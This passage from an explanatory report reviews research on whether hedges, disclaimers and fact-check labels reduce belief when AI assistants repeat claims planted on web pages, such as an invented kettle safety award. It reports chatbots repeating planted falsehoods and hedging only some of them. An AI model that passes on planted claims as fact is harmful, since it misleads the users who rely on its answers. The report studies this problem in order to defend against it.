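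Evidence within the answer had about as large an effect as clicking. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in the 2025 experiment happened to contradict themselves. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds, but its figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent make the share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. The questions also differed, so the contradictions may not explain the whole gap. But several participants cited the Brazil contradiction, which they could find without leaving the page, as their reason for rejecting the answer.

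### Standing disclaimers

A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" is meant to encourage checking in general. One group in Li and Aral's experiment comes close to testing this. Before rating any answers, 812 people read a short account of how Google's AI search works, including its pros and its cons, such as bias and misinterpreting sources. Their average trust differed by only 0.01 points from that of people who hadn't read the account, and they clicked slightly less. Among people who had never used generative AI, the account increased trust.

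Besides warning users, this text described how Google reduces errors, which may have reassured newcomers. A blunter warning might have more effect. The general warning that weakened persuasive chatbots appeared immediately before the conversation, whereas people don't pay the same attention to a permanent line of small print under a text box. Roughly 90% of people in the medical experiment noticed the hedges, but those hedges were the first words of the answers, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would notice a disclaimer.

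In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of respondents said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, so most of them would learn nothing new from a disclaimer. They would also have too much to check. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, two of which repeat planted claims. A reader with only the disclaimer would have to check all 100 to be sure of catching both. If the assistant instead hedged five answers, including those two, the reader would need to check only those five.

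### When the cited page is the planted page

Checking helped in these experiments because accurate information was one click or one question away. When an assistant repeats a planted claim, though, it has usually reported a false source correctly, so a reader who opens the link will find a page that agrees with the answer.

Because the source of a planted claim can confirm it, the results for right answers in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues may be a better guide to planted claims than the results for wrong ones. When the links supported the answer, they raised agreement from 67.2% to 73.4%. If a hedge sends more people to a page that confirms the claim, some may end up more convinced than they would have been without it.

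Common ideas about what makes an answer trustworthy also fail when the source itself contains the false claim. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues took 100% confidence to mean that the answer matched its source completely. By that standard, the answer about the Brindle award would merit 100% confidence. Participants also liked designs that quoted the relevant passage, partly because this would expose claims that the AI had invented. A quotation would not expose a planted claim, because it would match the answer exactly.

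Opening the page helps if the fake is visible there. Bixonimania's preprints contained admissions that they were made up, but mostly deep in the text. A seller's page may carry the company's name, but if the page is a blog called Kettle Notes, its address doesn't show who runs it. Hovering over the citation, the kind of check that Ding and colleagues counted, wouldn't reveal the problem.

Readers do better by looking at other sources, which is also the kind of check survey respondents reported most often. But a search for an obscure award may return only the maker's blog and pages that copied it. The useful evidence is then the lack of any mention by an awarding body or independent reviewer, which readers will notice only if they know to expect one. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much support an answer needs. Some thought one credible source was enough, others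 wanted several, and one suggested at least ten. Someone planting a claim can meet most of these standards by setting up more sites.

A hedge can help by directing readers to sources other than the cited page. Some low-confidence answers in the screenshot experiment advised readers to double-check elsewhere, though the experiment didn't test whether anyone would. For the kettle, the equivalent would be "The only page reporting this award belongs to the kettle's maker, and I couldn't find it on any safety body's list of winners." To write that truthfully, the assistant has to search for the lists itself, which takes a few seconds and is a check most readers would never make.

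## Experiments with satire and fact-check labels

Chatbots that repeated Germain's hot-dog ranking sometimes added that it might be a joke. The closest tests of that wording are studies of the labels that social media platforms attach to doubtful posts. Researchers have shown people the same false post with and without a label and compared what they believed.

### Labelling a post as humour

Many people mistake satire for news. *Maybe you know that article is satire* (Nieman Lab, 2019) describes a survey by Garrett, Bond and Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, who asked more than 800 Americans every two weeks for six months about false political stories that were spreading widely. Of these stories, 23 came from the satirical site The Babylon Bee. For each of eight of them, at least 15% of Republicans thought the story was definitely true. Almost one in eight Democrats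 was certain that a story from The Onion, another satirical site, was true. In it, a White House adviser questioned the value of the rule of law.

Many readers take satirical articles at face value even when the site clearly labels them as satire, according to The Jakarta Post (2022). Journalists make the same mistake. In September 2022, a French television presenter attributed remarks invented by a parody Twitter account to the country's energy minister.

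The university's summary, *Flagging false Facebook posts as satire helps reduce belief* (2019), describes two experiments in which Garrett and Poulsen tested a label on the post itself. In early 2018, the researchers asked 218 American adults how strongly they believed two false claims: that people had cast millions of illegal votes in the 2016 presidential election, and that Russia had tampered with the vote tallies to get Donald Trump elected. They also asked participants to sign in to Facebook, so that participants would later believe they were seeing posts from their own feeds.

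About two weeks later, participants saw two Facebook posts, written by the researchers, that made those claims. One group saw a flag under each post stating that fact-checkers disputed it. For a second group, the flag stated that other Facebook users like them disputed the post, and for a third, that it came from a humour, parody or hoax site. The fourth group saw no flag.

People who saw either of the "disputed" flags believed the claims as much as they had two weeks earlier, and were still likely to say they would share the posts. Those who saw the humour flag believed the claims less and were less willing to share them. A second experiment, with a similar design and a more diverse sample of 610 people, had the same general results. People who saw the humour flag also rated the source as less credible, and they valued the warning.

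Garrett and Poulsen recorded people's beliefs in a first session and showed them the flags in a second session two weeks later. Having the earlier answers let them measure how much each person changed. They did not test whether the change lasted, which would have required questioning people again some time after the flags.

### Why the humour label may work better

Garrett suspects the humour flag worked because it explained why the post was false, which simply calling a claim false doesn't do. He suggests that "foreign propaganda" might also work better than "false", though the experiments didn't test that.

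The humour label also doesn't imply that anyone lied. A Republican who believes the claim about illegal votes might resent a fact-checker who disputes it, but has less reason to resent being told that the post was a joke. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because in larger experiments fact-check labels worked about as well on claims that suited the reader's politics as on claims that didn't, and sometimes better.

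The flags also differed in strength. "Disputed" leaves open who is right, while a flag saying that a post comes from a humour, parody or hoax site implies that it is probably invented. Readers could have taken "hoax" to mean that the post was a deliberate fake. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of stating more firmly that the post isn't serious.

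### From the label to "this may be satire"

Garrett and Poulsen's flag stated the publisher's humorous purpose as a fact. The phrase "self-identified humor" in their paper's title means that the site describes itself that way. An assistant's "this may be satire" is a guess, and would leave most readers thinking the page is probably serious.

Someone who plants a claim to deceive people has no reason to label it as humour, and Germain's page even included a statement that it was not satire. Satire would also be the wrong reason to doubt most planted claims. According to *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, satire typically relies on irony and exaggeration, and the announcement of the Brindle award contains neither. A shopper who opens Kettle Notes to see whether it is a joke will find a serious product page and may conclude that the assistant's doubt was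 unfounded.

If Garrett is right that the explanation is what persuades people, an assistant should give the reason that applies, for example that the maker owns the only page reporting the award. This caveat states a fact about the source, so it is closer to the humour flag than "this may be satire" is.

A caveat on a planted claim has two advantages over the labels Garrett and Poulsen tested. First, many others also made the claims about illegal votes and Russian tampering, so learning that one post was a joke was no reason to stop believing them. The Brindle award has only one source, so a reader who discounts that source has no other evidence for the claim. Second, most people have no opinion about the Brindle kettle before they ask, whereas many of Garrett and Poulsen's participants probably had firm views about the election.

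### "Disputed" against "Rated false"

Facebook began putting "Disputed" tags on false stories in December 2016 and dropped them a year later. Lyons (2017) wrote in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles* that the company did so because research suggested that a strong image, such as a red flag, next to an article might entrench deeply held beliefs.

Clayton, Blair and colleagues, in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, tested the tags in May 2017, while Facebook was still using them. They recruited 2,994 Americans online. Most participants saw nine political headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Six were false, including one claiming that Trump had sent his own plane to transport 200 stranded Marines. In some groups, four of the false headlines had a tag reading either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Participants rated each headline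 from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

| Tag on the false headline | Average rating | Rated it somewhat or very accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 29% |
| "Disputed" | 1.73 | 19% |
| "Rated false" | 1.62 | 16% |

"Disputed" is a hedge and "Rated false" is a correction, so this is a direct comparison of soft and firm wording. The correction reduced belief by 13 percentage points and the hedge by 10, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Softening the wording therefore weakened the effect much less than leaving out the tag would have.

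Other experiments found smaller effects for "Disputed". Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people 24 headlines and found that a "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" tag lowered the share who thought a false headline was accurate from 22.0% to 18.7%. They suggest that many participants didn't notice or understand the tag. Clayton and colleagues' participants may have been more alert because they had first been asked to judge some political statements as true or false.

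Garrett and Poulsen found no detectable effect of the fact-checker flag, but their experiments could have missed a modest one. Their first experiment had about 55 people per group. Reliably detecting a drop from 29% to 19% would take about 285 people per group if each person gave one rating. Having each person rate two posts and comparing their ratings with their earlier answers would reduce that number, but an effect as small as 3 points could still go undetected. The "Disputed" label seems to lower belief by 0 to 10 points, depending on whether people notice it.

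This evidence doesn't support Facebook's fear that flags entrench false beliefs. Garrett and Poulsen found no flag that strengthened belief in a false claim. Clayton and colleagues found no consistent difference in the labels' effect between headlines that suited a reader's politics and ones that didn't. In the larger experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, the tag worked about twice as well on headlines that suited the reader's politics.

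Platforms have nonetheless used firm labels sparingly. The Markup (2021) collected Facebook feeds from more than 2,200 people in December 2020 and January 2021. Of the 682 flagged posts in those feeds, 12 were labeled "false".

### Belief below the baseline

Clayton and colleagues also asked 433 people to rate the same claims without seeing any headlines, as a baseline. Untagged false headlines raised the average rating only 0.05 points above this baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. The average rating was 0.19 points below the baseline for headlines tagged "Disputed" and 0.30 points below for those tagged "Rated false".

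The protection share for "Disputed" would be (0.05 + 0.19) ÷ 0.05, or 480%. That number means little, because the headlines did almost no harm without the tag. More usefully, the result shows that a label can leave people better informed than if they had never seen the claim. Someone who has never heard about Trump's plane and the Marines may find the story plausible when asked, and the tag gives them a reason to doubt it.

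In the medical experiment, by contrast, people who read hedged wrong answers still did worse than people who saw no AI answer. The hedges appeared at random, whereas the fact-checkers' tags appeared only on false headlines. The unhedged AI answers also did far more harm than the headlines. One likely reason is that the assistant answered a question people had, whereas the headlines covered things they hadn't asked about, such as Trump's plane.

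The general warning in Clayton's experiment resembles a standing disclaimer. Before seeing any headlines, some participants read a message about misleading articles with advice on how to spot them. The message lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and of true ones by 0.12, so it made people slightly more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. It also didn't make the specific tags more effective.

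### People who distrust the labeller

The best estimate of the average effect of warning labels comes from Martel and Rand's *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), which pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, all in the United States. Ten experiments measured belief and 11 measured willingness to share (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work*, 2024). Participants saw true and false posts, and the treatment groups saw warning labels on most of the false ones.

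Labels cut belief in the false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, in relative terms. In Clayton's experiment, 29% of people believed an untagged headline, and a 27.6% relative cut would leave about 21% believing it. Neither reduction is a protection share, because the calculation doesn't include people who never saw the posts.

Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, labels cut belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. The effect on belief was less than half the average, while the effect on sharing was about two-thirds of it. One of Martel and Rand's five explanations could account for this difference: people may avoid sharing a labelled post to protect their reputation, even if they don't accept the label. Another is that a label prompts people to look at the post more critically and notice other signs that it is false. If so, a hedge from an assistant could help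 even users who don't trust the assistant's judgement.

Sharing is also the outcome that platforms can observe. *Fact-checking works*, published by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites Meta's figure that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a false post decide not to after seeing a fact-check warning. Some of them might have changed their minds without the warning, and the figure doesn't show what they believed.

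Who issues the warning may also matter. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) calls the evidence on this question mixed. It describes a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which fact-checkers' labels discouraged people from sharing false stories more than labels attributed to news media, the public or AI did. An assistant's hedge has a further weakness. A fact-check label comes from someone other than the person who posted the claim, so the reader can side with one against the other, whereas an assistant both repeats the claim and casts doubt on it.

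### Soft labels on AI-generated images

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested a label almost as soft as "this may be satire". They showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each, with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post implied that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Some people saw their post without a label, and others saw it with a small banner underneath.

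Participants then answered unrelated questions about their emotions, reasoning or values before rating whether the claim was true. The effects therefore outlasted a short distraction. Most of the experiments with hedged AI answers didn't test whether their effects lasted that long.

The researchers report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. A drop of 0.25 standard deviations would leave the average person who saw a label believing the claim about as much as someone at the 40th percentile of those who saw none.

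| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | First | −0.14 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 |
| "False" | First | −0.23 |
| "Could mislead people" with "AI-generated" | Second | −0.34 |
| "Could mislead people" with "altered" | Second | −0.28 |

In the second experiment, adding the statement that the image "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations on average across the versions of the label. The effects in Clayton's experiment were 0.26 for "Disputed" and 0.38 for "Rated false". The studies used different claims and layouts, so they are only roughly comparable, but soft labels lowered belief modestly in both.

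The "AI-generated" label lowered belief even though it gave no verdict on the claim. It had little effect on whether people said they would share a post, whereas "Manipulated" and "False" reduced sharing. Wittenberg and colleagues cite a separate study in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people doubt both true and false ones, because they assumed AI had made up the whole story. A label like this on every assistant answer would have the same problem as a standing disclaimer.

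Some participants said they hadn't noticed the banner at first, even though they saw only one post. A hedge in the text of an AI answer is harder to miss than a banner under an image, at least for someone who reads the whole answer.

### Unlabelled claims gain credibility

Labels can also affect how readers judge unlabelled claims. If a platform labels some false posts, a reader may suppose that someone has checked the rest and found nothing wrong. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect. Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference "is actually perfectly rational", because readers can't tell whether an unlabelled story has passed a check or is still waiting for one.

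In their first experiment, half of the false headlines in the treatment group had a "Disputed" tag. In that group, 22.9% of participants thought the untagged false headlines were accurate, compared with 22.0% in a control group that saw no tags. The increase was about a third as large as the effect of the tag. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

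The second experiment had 1,568 participants who were willing to share political content online. One group saw a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw the same stamps, plus a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| False headline | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No stamps on any headline | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
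| Unstamped, while others had "FALSE" stamps | 36.2% |

The stamps still reduced willingness to share false headlines overall. Averaged over stamped and unstamped false headlines, about 21% of participants in the "FALSE" stamp group would have considered sharing one, compared with 29.8% in the control group.

The effect matters for assistants because they hedge only some of the planted claims they repeat. In the 2024 NewsGuard audit, chatbots hedged 16% of the false claims they repeated. A simplified version of the model by Pennycook and colleagues, which leaves out mistaken labels, shows how a reader might interpret an answer with no hedge:

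**chance that an unhedged claim is true = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − c))**

Here *p* is the chance the reader would give the claim of being true if the assistant never hedged, and *c* is the share of false claims that the reader thinks the assistant hedges. Suppose a shopper's *p* for claims like the Brindle award is 60%. If they know that the assistant hedges 16% of false claims, they give an unhedged claim a 64% chance of being true. If they think it hedges 90%, they give it a 94% chance.

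Whether the hedges help overall depends on how often readers think the assistant hedges false claims. The assistant hedges 16 out of 100 false claims. Suppose readers reject all 16. Readers who have the right idea of the hedging rate give the other 84 a 64% chance of being true, so their average belief across all 100 is 54%, below the 60% they would have without any hedging. Readers who think the assistant hedges 90% of false claims have an average belief of 79%, so occasional hedging misleads them more than no hedging would.

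This calculation assumes that people reason about missing hedges, and the evidence for that is mixed. Clayton and colleagues found no significant increase in belief in untagged false headlines. But their study was too small to detect an effect of the size Pennycook and colleagues had found, and its estimates of 0.02 and 0.04 points on the four-point scale were similar to that effect.

The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to how an AI assistant behaves, because it included both hedged and unhedged answers, but its results were mixed. Seeing hedges on some answers made people more likely to accept unhedged answers that were right, as the implied truth effect predicts, but not unhedged answers that were wrong. The samples were too small to settle the question.

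Pennycook and colleagues found that when true headlines were stamped "TRUE" as well, unstamped headlines no longer gained credibility, and people became slightly less willing to share them, because a missing stamp now meant that nobody had checked. An assistant could do something similar by stating which claims it had confirmed with an independent source. In an answer about three kettles, it might write that a safety body's own list confirms one award, that it found no independent confirmation of the Brindle award, and that it hadn't checked the third. But if the assistant mistook a second site run by the kettle's maker for an independent source, it would wrongly confirm the planted claim.

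## What people remember of a hedged claim days later

Nearly all the experiments described so far measured belief within minutes of the hedge or label. A shopper who reads about the Brindle kettle on Monday may not buy one until Saturday, and by then may recognize the award but have forgotten the reason to doubt it. Memory researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly with trivia, and one team tested hedges directly.

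### "Impossible" statements two days later

In *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*, Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019) had people read statements paired with words expressing probability. Two days later, the same people rated how true those statements and some new ones were. The first study used words with opposite meanings ("certain" and "impossible"), and the next three used only words that cast doubt on the statements. In all four studies, people rated the statements they had read as more likely to be true than the new ones.

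The new statements serve as a no-exposure baseline, so this result means that the hedges' protection share was below 100%, but not necessarily zero. In an invented example, people rate new statements 3.0 on a six-point scale and repeated statements without a qualifier 3.4. If repeated statements marked "improbable" score 3.1, the hedge has removed 75% of the harm. If they score 3.4, it has removed none. In both cases, the doubtful statements score higher than the new ones. The paper's subtitle makes the stronger claim that qualifying language "does not influence later truth judgments". Supporting that claim requires comparing doubtful qualifiers with confident ones or none at all.

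Three more studies by Stanley and colleagues suggested that the effect didn't depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers, so remembering a hedge may not be enough to protect a reader. On Saturday, a shopper might recall that the assistant had called the award improbable and still find it more believable than an award they had never heard of.

### Why a familiar claim seems truer

Stanley and colleagues attribute their result to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues, in which people judged statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, they judged a mix of old and new statements and rated the old ones as more valid, whether or not they were true.

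The usual explanation is that reading a statement once makes it easier to read the next time. Hassan and Barber (2021) explain in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that true statements also tend to be easy to process, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. They rarely notice when a statement feels easy only because they have read it before. A hedge doesn't interrupt this process, because reading "it is improbable that the Brindle kettle won an award" makes the link between the kettle and the award more familiar, much as the bare claim would.

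A claim can seem truer because it is easy to read, even if it isn't repeated. Zhang and Schwarz, in *Truth from familiar turns of phrase*, showed that English speakers usually put "more than" before large numbers and "less than" before small ones. People were more likely to accept new claims that followed this pattern, even when they knew the number was arbitrary. The experiment didn't involve AI text, but language models tend to write in common phrases, so a planted claim could read more smoothly in an assistant's answer than on the original page.

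Ease of reading probably isn't the whole explanation. *Illusory implications* presents evidence that seeing a statement also changes belief in other statements it implies, sometimes making them seem less true. Repetition is unlikely to make a sentence more difficult to read, so the reader must also be absorbing some of its content. A shopper who has read about the award might therefore become more inclined to think the kettle is safe, even though no hedge about the award mentions safety.

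Repeating a statement makes people rate it as slightly truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. That would put the average rating of a repeated statement at about the 64th percentile of ratings for new ones. For news headlines, the estimate was 0.17 standard deviations.

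How long the effect of repetition lasts is less clear. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. Repeated statements had an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The gap shrank as the delay grew but was still there after a month. Ye and colleagues found no steady decline across studies. Their estimates of the effect were 0.46 with no delay, 0.36 for delays of up to a week and 0.25 for longer ones, but these differences could be due to chance or to other differences between the studies.

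### Whether doubtful wording reduces the effect

Ye and colleagues also compared studies that gave people a sign that a statement was false with studies that didn't. The signs included doubtful qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that", unreliable sources and fact-checkers' labels. Without a sign, the illusory truth effect was 0.43. With one, the effect reversed on average, and people rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones.

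Doubtful qualifiers lowered the effect by 0.57, with a plausible range of 0.29 to 0.87. Dividing this reduction by 0.43 gives a protection share of roughly 130%, and even the low end of the range gives about 67%. The calculation is crude because it rests on seven estimates from an exploratory analysis, and because the reduction, unlike the 0.43, is adjusted for other differences between studies.

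This result is much more hopeful than that of Stanley and colleagues, and timing may explain part of the disagreement. The meta-analysis includes tests given right after reading as well as tests given weeks later, and a hedge should work best soon after people read it. A similar protection does seem to fade. The illusory truth effect is 0.10 when people judge whether a statement is true as they first read it, compared with 0.47 when they read passively. Ye and colleagues cite research in which this benefit disappeared after about two days, the same delay that Stanley and colleagues used.

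Unreliable sources lowered the effect by 0.73, which seems to favour source caveats. But some of these studies gave participants a blunt rule, for example that every statement in a woman's voice was false. A shopper who learns that a claim comes from the kettle's maker gets a much vaguer warning. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* describes a closer test, where researchers labelled some statements as advertising and others as scientific studies. Repeated statements later seemed truer with either label. The advertising statements scored a little lower, but the difference could easily be chance. If readers treat a blog's name the way these participants treated the advertising label, "according to Kettle Notes" will do little to protect them a few days later.

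### Satirical headlines

The illusory truth effect also occurs with satire, where the content itself gives readers a reason for doubt. In the master's thesis *Medium of mass misinformation* (Lin, 2022), people rated how interesting 80 headlines were, half of them real and half from satirical outlets. Two days later, they rated the truth of a mix of old and new headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

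Among 110 people in the first experiment, old headlines averaged 3.22 and new ones 3.04. In the second, with 206 people, the averages were 3.27 and 3.11. A rise of this size is equivalent to people rating about one headline in six a point higher. Satirical headlines gained about as much as real ones in the first experiment and slightly less in the second. One reading left people a little less sure that the satire was false, but its overall average stayed on the "false" side of the scale in both experiments, at 2.89 and 3.00.

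In the second experiment, half of the participants first read a notice that some headlines came from a satirical site and were false. Like a standing disclaimer, it didn't identify which ones. The notice made no detectable difference to the effect of repetition. Some participants mentioned satire in their comments at the end of the first session, but no comments from the second session mentioned anything from the notice. Lin suggests that they had forgotten it, though the experiment didn't directly test their memory. In contrast, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) found that warning people that some trivia claims were false reduced the effect when they read the warning before the claims.

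A caveat such as "this may be satire" applies to one particular claim, but readers still have to remember it.

### Keeping the claim and losing its source

Memory researchers distinguish between recollection, which brings back details such as where a claim came from, and familiarity, the sense of having met the claim before. Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, tested what happens when recollection fails. People read false headlines once or three times, then read corrections, and took a memory test one to three days later. Repeating a false headline helped people remember the true version if they remembered the correction, but led to more errors if they had forgotten the correction.

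Over time, people forget the source of some things they still remember. In *The effects of delay on objective memory and on the subjective experience of forgetting*, people tried to recall words and the background on which each had appeared. They recalled 8.5 words on average after a short delay and 5.0 after a longer one. They identified the right background for 82% of the words they recalled correctly after the short delay, and for 68% after the longer one.

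How believable a claim is affects which labels people remember. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* describes a study by Vorms and colleagues in which people read statements marked "true" or "false". They later remembered the "true" marks better for plausible statements and the "false" marks better for implausible ones. Readers would probably remember that someone had questioned Germain's hot-dog championship, but they are more likely to forget doubts about a kettle's safety award because the award is easy to believe.

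Hedges can make a claim easier to remember. Liu and Fox Tree (2012), in *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling*, had people listen to spontaneous speech containing exact quantities, some of them hedged. Listeners were less likely to repeat the hedged quantities when they retold the conversation, but remembered them better when answering questions. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) reports the suggestion that memory improves because a hedge makes listeners engage more deeply with the detail. Fewer people may therefore pass on a planted claim if it is hedged, but readers may remember it for longer, which does harm if they forget the hedge.

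The wording of a hedge may matter too. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) review evidence that people who read "not X" tend to forget the "not" and remember X. Earlier evidence suggested that negative phrases such as "this is probably not real" work better because they direct attention to reasons for doubt. If readers forget the "not" within a few days, these phrases lose part of that advantage.

Two recent studies measured how well people remember that something came from an AI. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, some groups read texts with a label naming AI as the source. Of the people in those groups, 58.5% said the text had given no source, and only about 35% correctly named ChatGPT or AI. Some of them had probably never noticed the label. The worked example in the first section assumed that 70% of readers remember a hedge. If only 35% do, the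 share protected falls from about 19% to about 9%.

In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they tried to identify which ideas and sentences had involved the AI. When the AI came up with the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both alone. Accuracy fell by less than that. If people were right 90% of the time about work they had done alone, for example, they would be right 31% of the time about these ideas. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

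People who write with an AI can get confused because they have to separate its contribution from their own, a problem that people who only read its answers don't face. But a shopper who asks an assistant about kettles and then writes a shortlist is in much the same position as the participants, and may list the award without its caveat.

### The sleeper effect

Persuasion researchers study a related pattern called the sleeper effect. A person reads an argument and learns that its source is unreliable, so at first they discount it. Later, they still remember the argument but no longer connect it with the source, and they agree with it more than they did initially.

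A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín found that the sleeper effect occurs only when both the argument and the reason to distrust it make a strong impression at the start. The effect is larger when people are motivated and able to think about the message, and when they learn the reason for distrust after the message.

A source caveat often comes after the claim, as in "The Brindle kettle won a national safety award, though the only page reporting this belongs to the kettle's maker." A user who asked the question is also likely to be motivated. Both conditions favor a sleeper effect, in which a discounted message becomes more persuasive over time. But a one-line claim contains little argument, so the effect is more likely when the assistant goes on to describe the award and the tests behind it.

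*The continued influence effect and situation models* proposes that the order matters because people who learn about a source's credibility early build it into their understanding of the event, while those who learn about it late store it as a separate memory, with a temporary link to the event that decays. The researchers put a 45-minute delay before their test, filled with tasks such as checking sums and reading *The Great Gatsby*, which they expected to be long enough for the link to fade. On this account, an assistant should put the caveat first, as in "The only page that mentions a safety award for the Brindle kettle belongs to its maker."

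A hedge can lose its value even if nobody comes to believe the hedged claim more strongly. In this invented example, belief in the bare claim falls over a week, while belief in the hedged claim stays the same:

| | Straight after reading | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the award, bare claim | 60% | 50% |
| Believe the award, hedged claim | 45% | 45% |
| Believe the award, never saw the claim | 20% | 20% |
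| Protection share | 37.5% | 17% |

A true sleeper effect would require the hedged group's figure to rise, for example from 45% to 48%. A study that followed only that group would find no change over the week and miss the loss of more than half of the protection.

### Whether understanding a claim means accepting it

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people have to accept a claim to understand it, a view he traced to the philosopher Spinoza. If he is right, a hedge is at a disadvantage from the start, because a reader first takes in "the kettle won an award" as true and then has to make an extra effort to mark it as false. Descartes held instead that people understand a claim first and then decide whether to believe it.

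In an experiment published in 1990, Gilbert, Krull and Malone taught people invented vocabulary through statements such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a second task interrupted them just after they saw that word. Interrupted participants later mistook more of the false statements for true ones, but not more of the true ones for false. In 1993, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone gave people crime reports in which red text marked false details. People who had to do another task while reading recommended longer prison sentences when the false details made the crime look worse.

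Hasson, Simmons and Todorov objected in 2005 that the invented vocabulary biased the test. Learning that a monishna is not a star tells a reader almost nothing about monishnas, so there is little to remember. When they used statements that were informative even if false, interruptions no longer made people remember false statements as true.

In 2013, Nadarevic and Erdfelder tested people's memory for trivia from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. People who knew this in advance remembered the source of true and false statements equally well, even after a week, which fits Descartes's account of belief better than Spinoza's. Knowing how reliable the sources were did not improve memory for statements from the half-right source.

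That last result suggests that hedges could be harder to remember than corrections, even if Gilbert was wrong about automatic belief. "True" and "false" are definite labels a reader can attach to a claim, whereas "may be true" resembles the half-right source.

*Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* reports that most studies find either that people remember truth and falsity equally well or that they remember truth better. People can also tend to guess "true" without automatically believing the statements they meet. Brashier and Marsh (2019) argue that people infer truth partly from base rates, so someone who has forgotten a label may guess "true" because most statements they meet are true. Someone whose assistant is usually right has even more reason to guess that way.

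### Trivia and questions that people ask

Most of these experiments use trivia that few people know and nobody has feelings about, unlike a claim that a user has asked about. *The face of illusory truth*, for example, includes the true statement that an ostrich's eyes are bigger than its brain and the false one that a queen bee lays an average of 500 eggs a day. Participants read dozens of such statements in a row and had no stake in any of them.

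The trivia experiments may overstate how quickly hedges lose their value, at least for claims that matter to the reader. A shopper who asks about the Brindle kettle reads one answer and wants to know whether it is right. Having only one hedge to remember should help, as should thinking about whether the claim is true while reading it. The shopper may also decide right away, before forgetting the hedge. The experiments may be a better guide to claims that an assistant mentions in passing, such as a line about the award in an answer comparing ten kettles.

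A planted claim is also more dangerous than trivia because the company behind it can keep repeating it, for example by printing the award on the box and in its advertisements. In laboratory studies, people tend to believe a statement more when they see it again, which is called the illusory truth effect. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose with the number of repetitions.

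Asking about a claim can also make it more familiar. Zhang and Schwarz cite an experiment in which just mentioning a topic, such as a hen's body temperature, made people more likely to accept a specific claim about it later. Someone who asks whether the Brindle kettle won an award has already linked the two, so even if the assistant leaves the claim out of its answer, they may still be more likely to believe it than someone who never saw it.

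A direct test of whether a hedge's effect lasts should question different people right after reading and a week later, because judging the claim on the first day could weaken the illusory truth effect. About 170 people per group are enough to test immediate belief. In the invented example above, however, hedged and bare claims differ by only 5 points after a week, and detecting that difference would take about 1,600 people per group.

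## Warnings and corrections against a claim already read

A warning sometimes arrives after the reader has taken in a claim. ChatGPT gave Gizmodo its caveat about the hot-dog ranking only after a follow-up question. A shopper may see the Brindle award printed on the kettle's box, ask an assistant about it a day later, and then read that only the maker reports it. Psychologists have studied for decades how much of a claim's influence a later warning can undo. Most of their experiments used corrections, which are stronger than hedges, so the results help show the most a hedge could achieve.

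### The warehouse fire

The standard test comes from a 1994 study by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. American students read a series of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, as if reading a newspaper. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's False, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the study with a French translation of the 15 messages. The sixth message mentions reports that cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders had been in a closet before the fire. In the thirteenth, a police investigator states that the closet had been empty.

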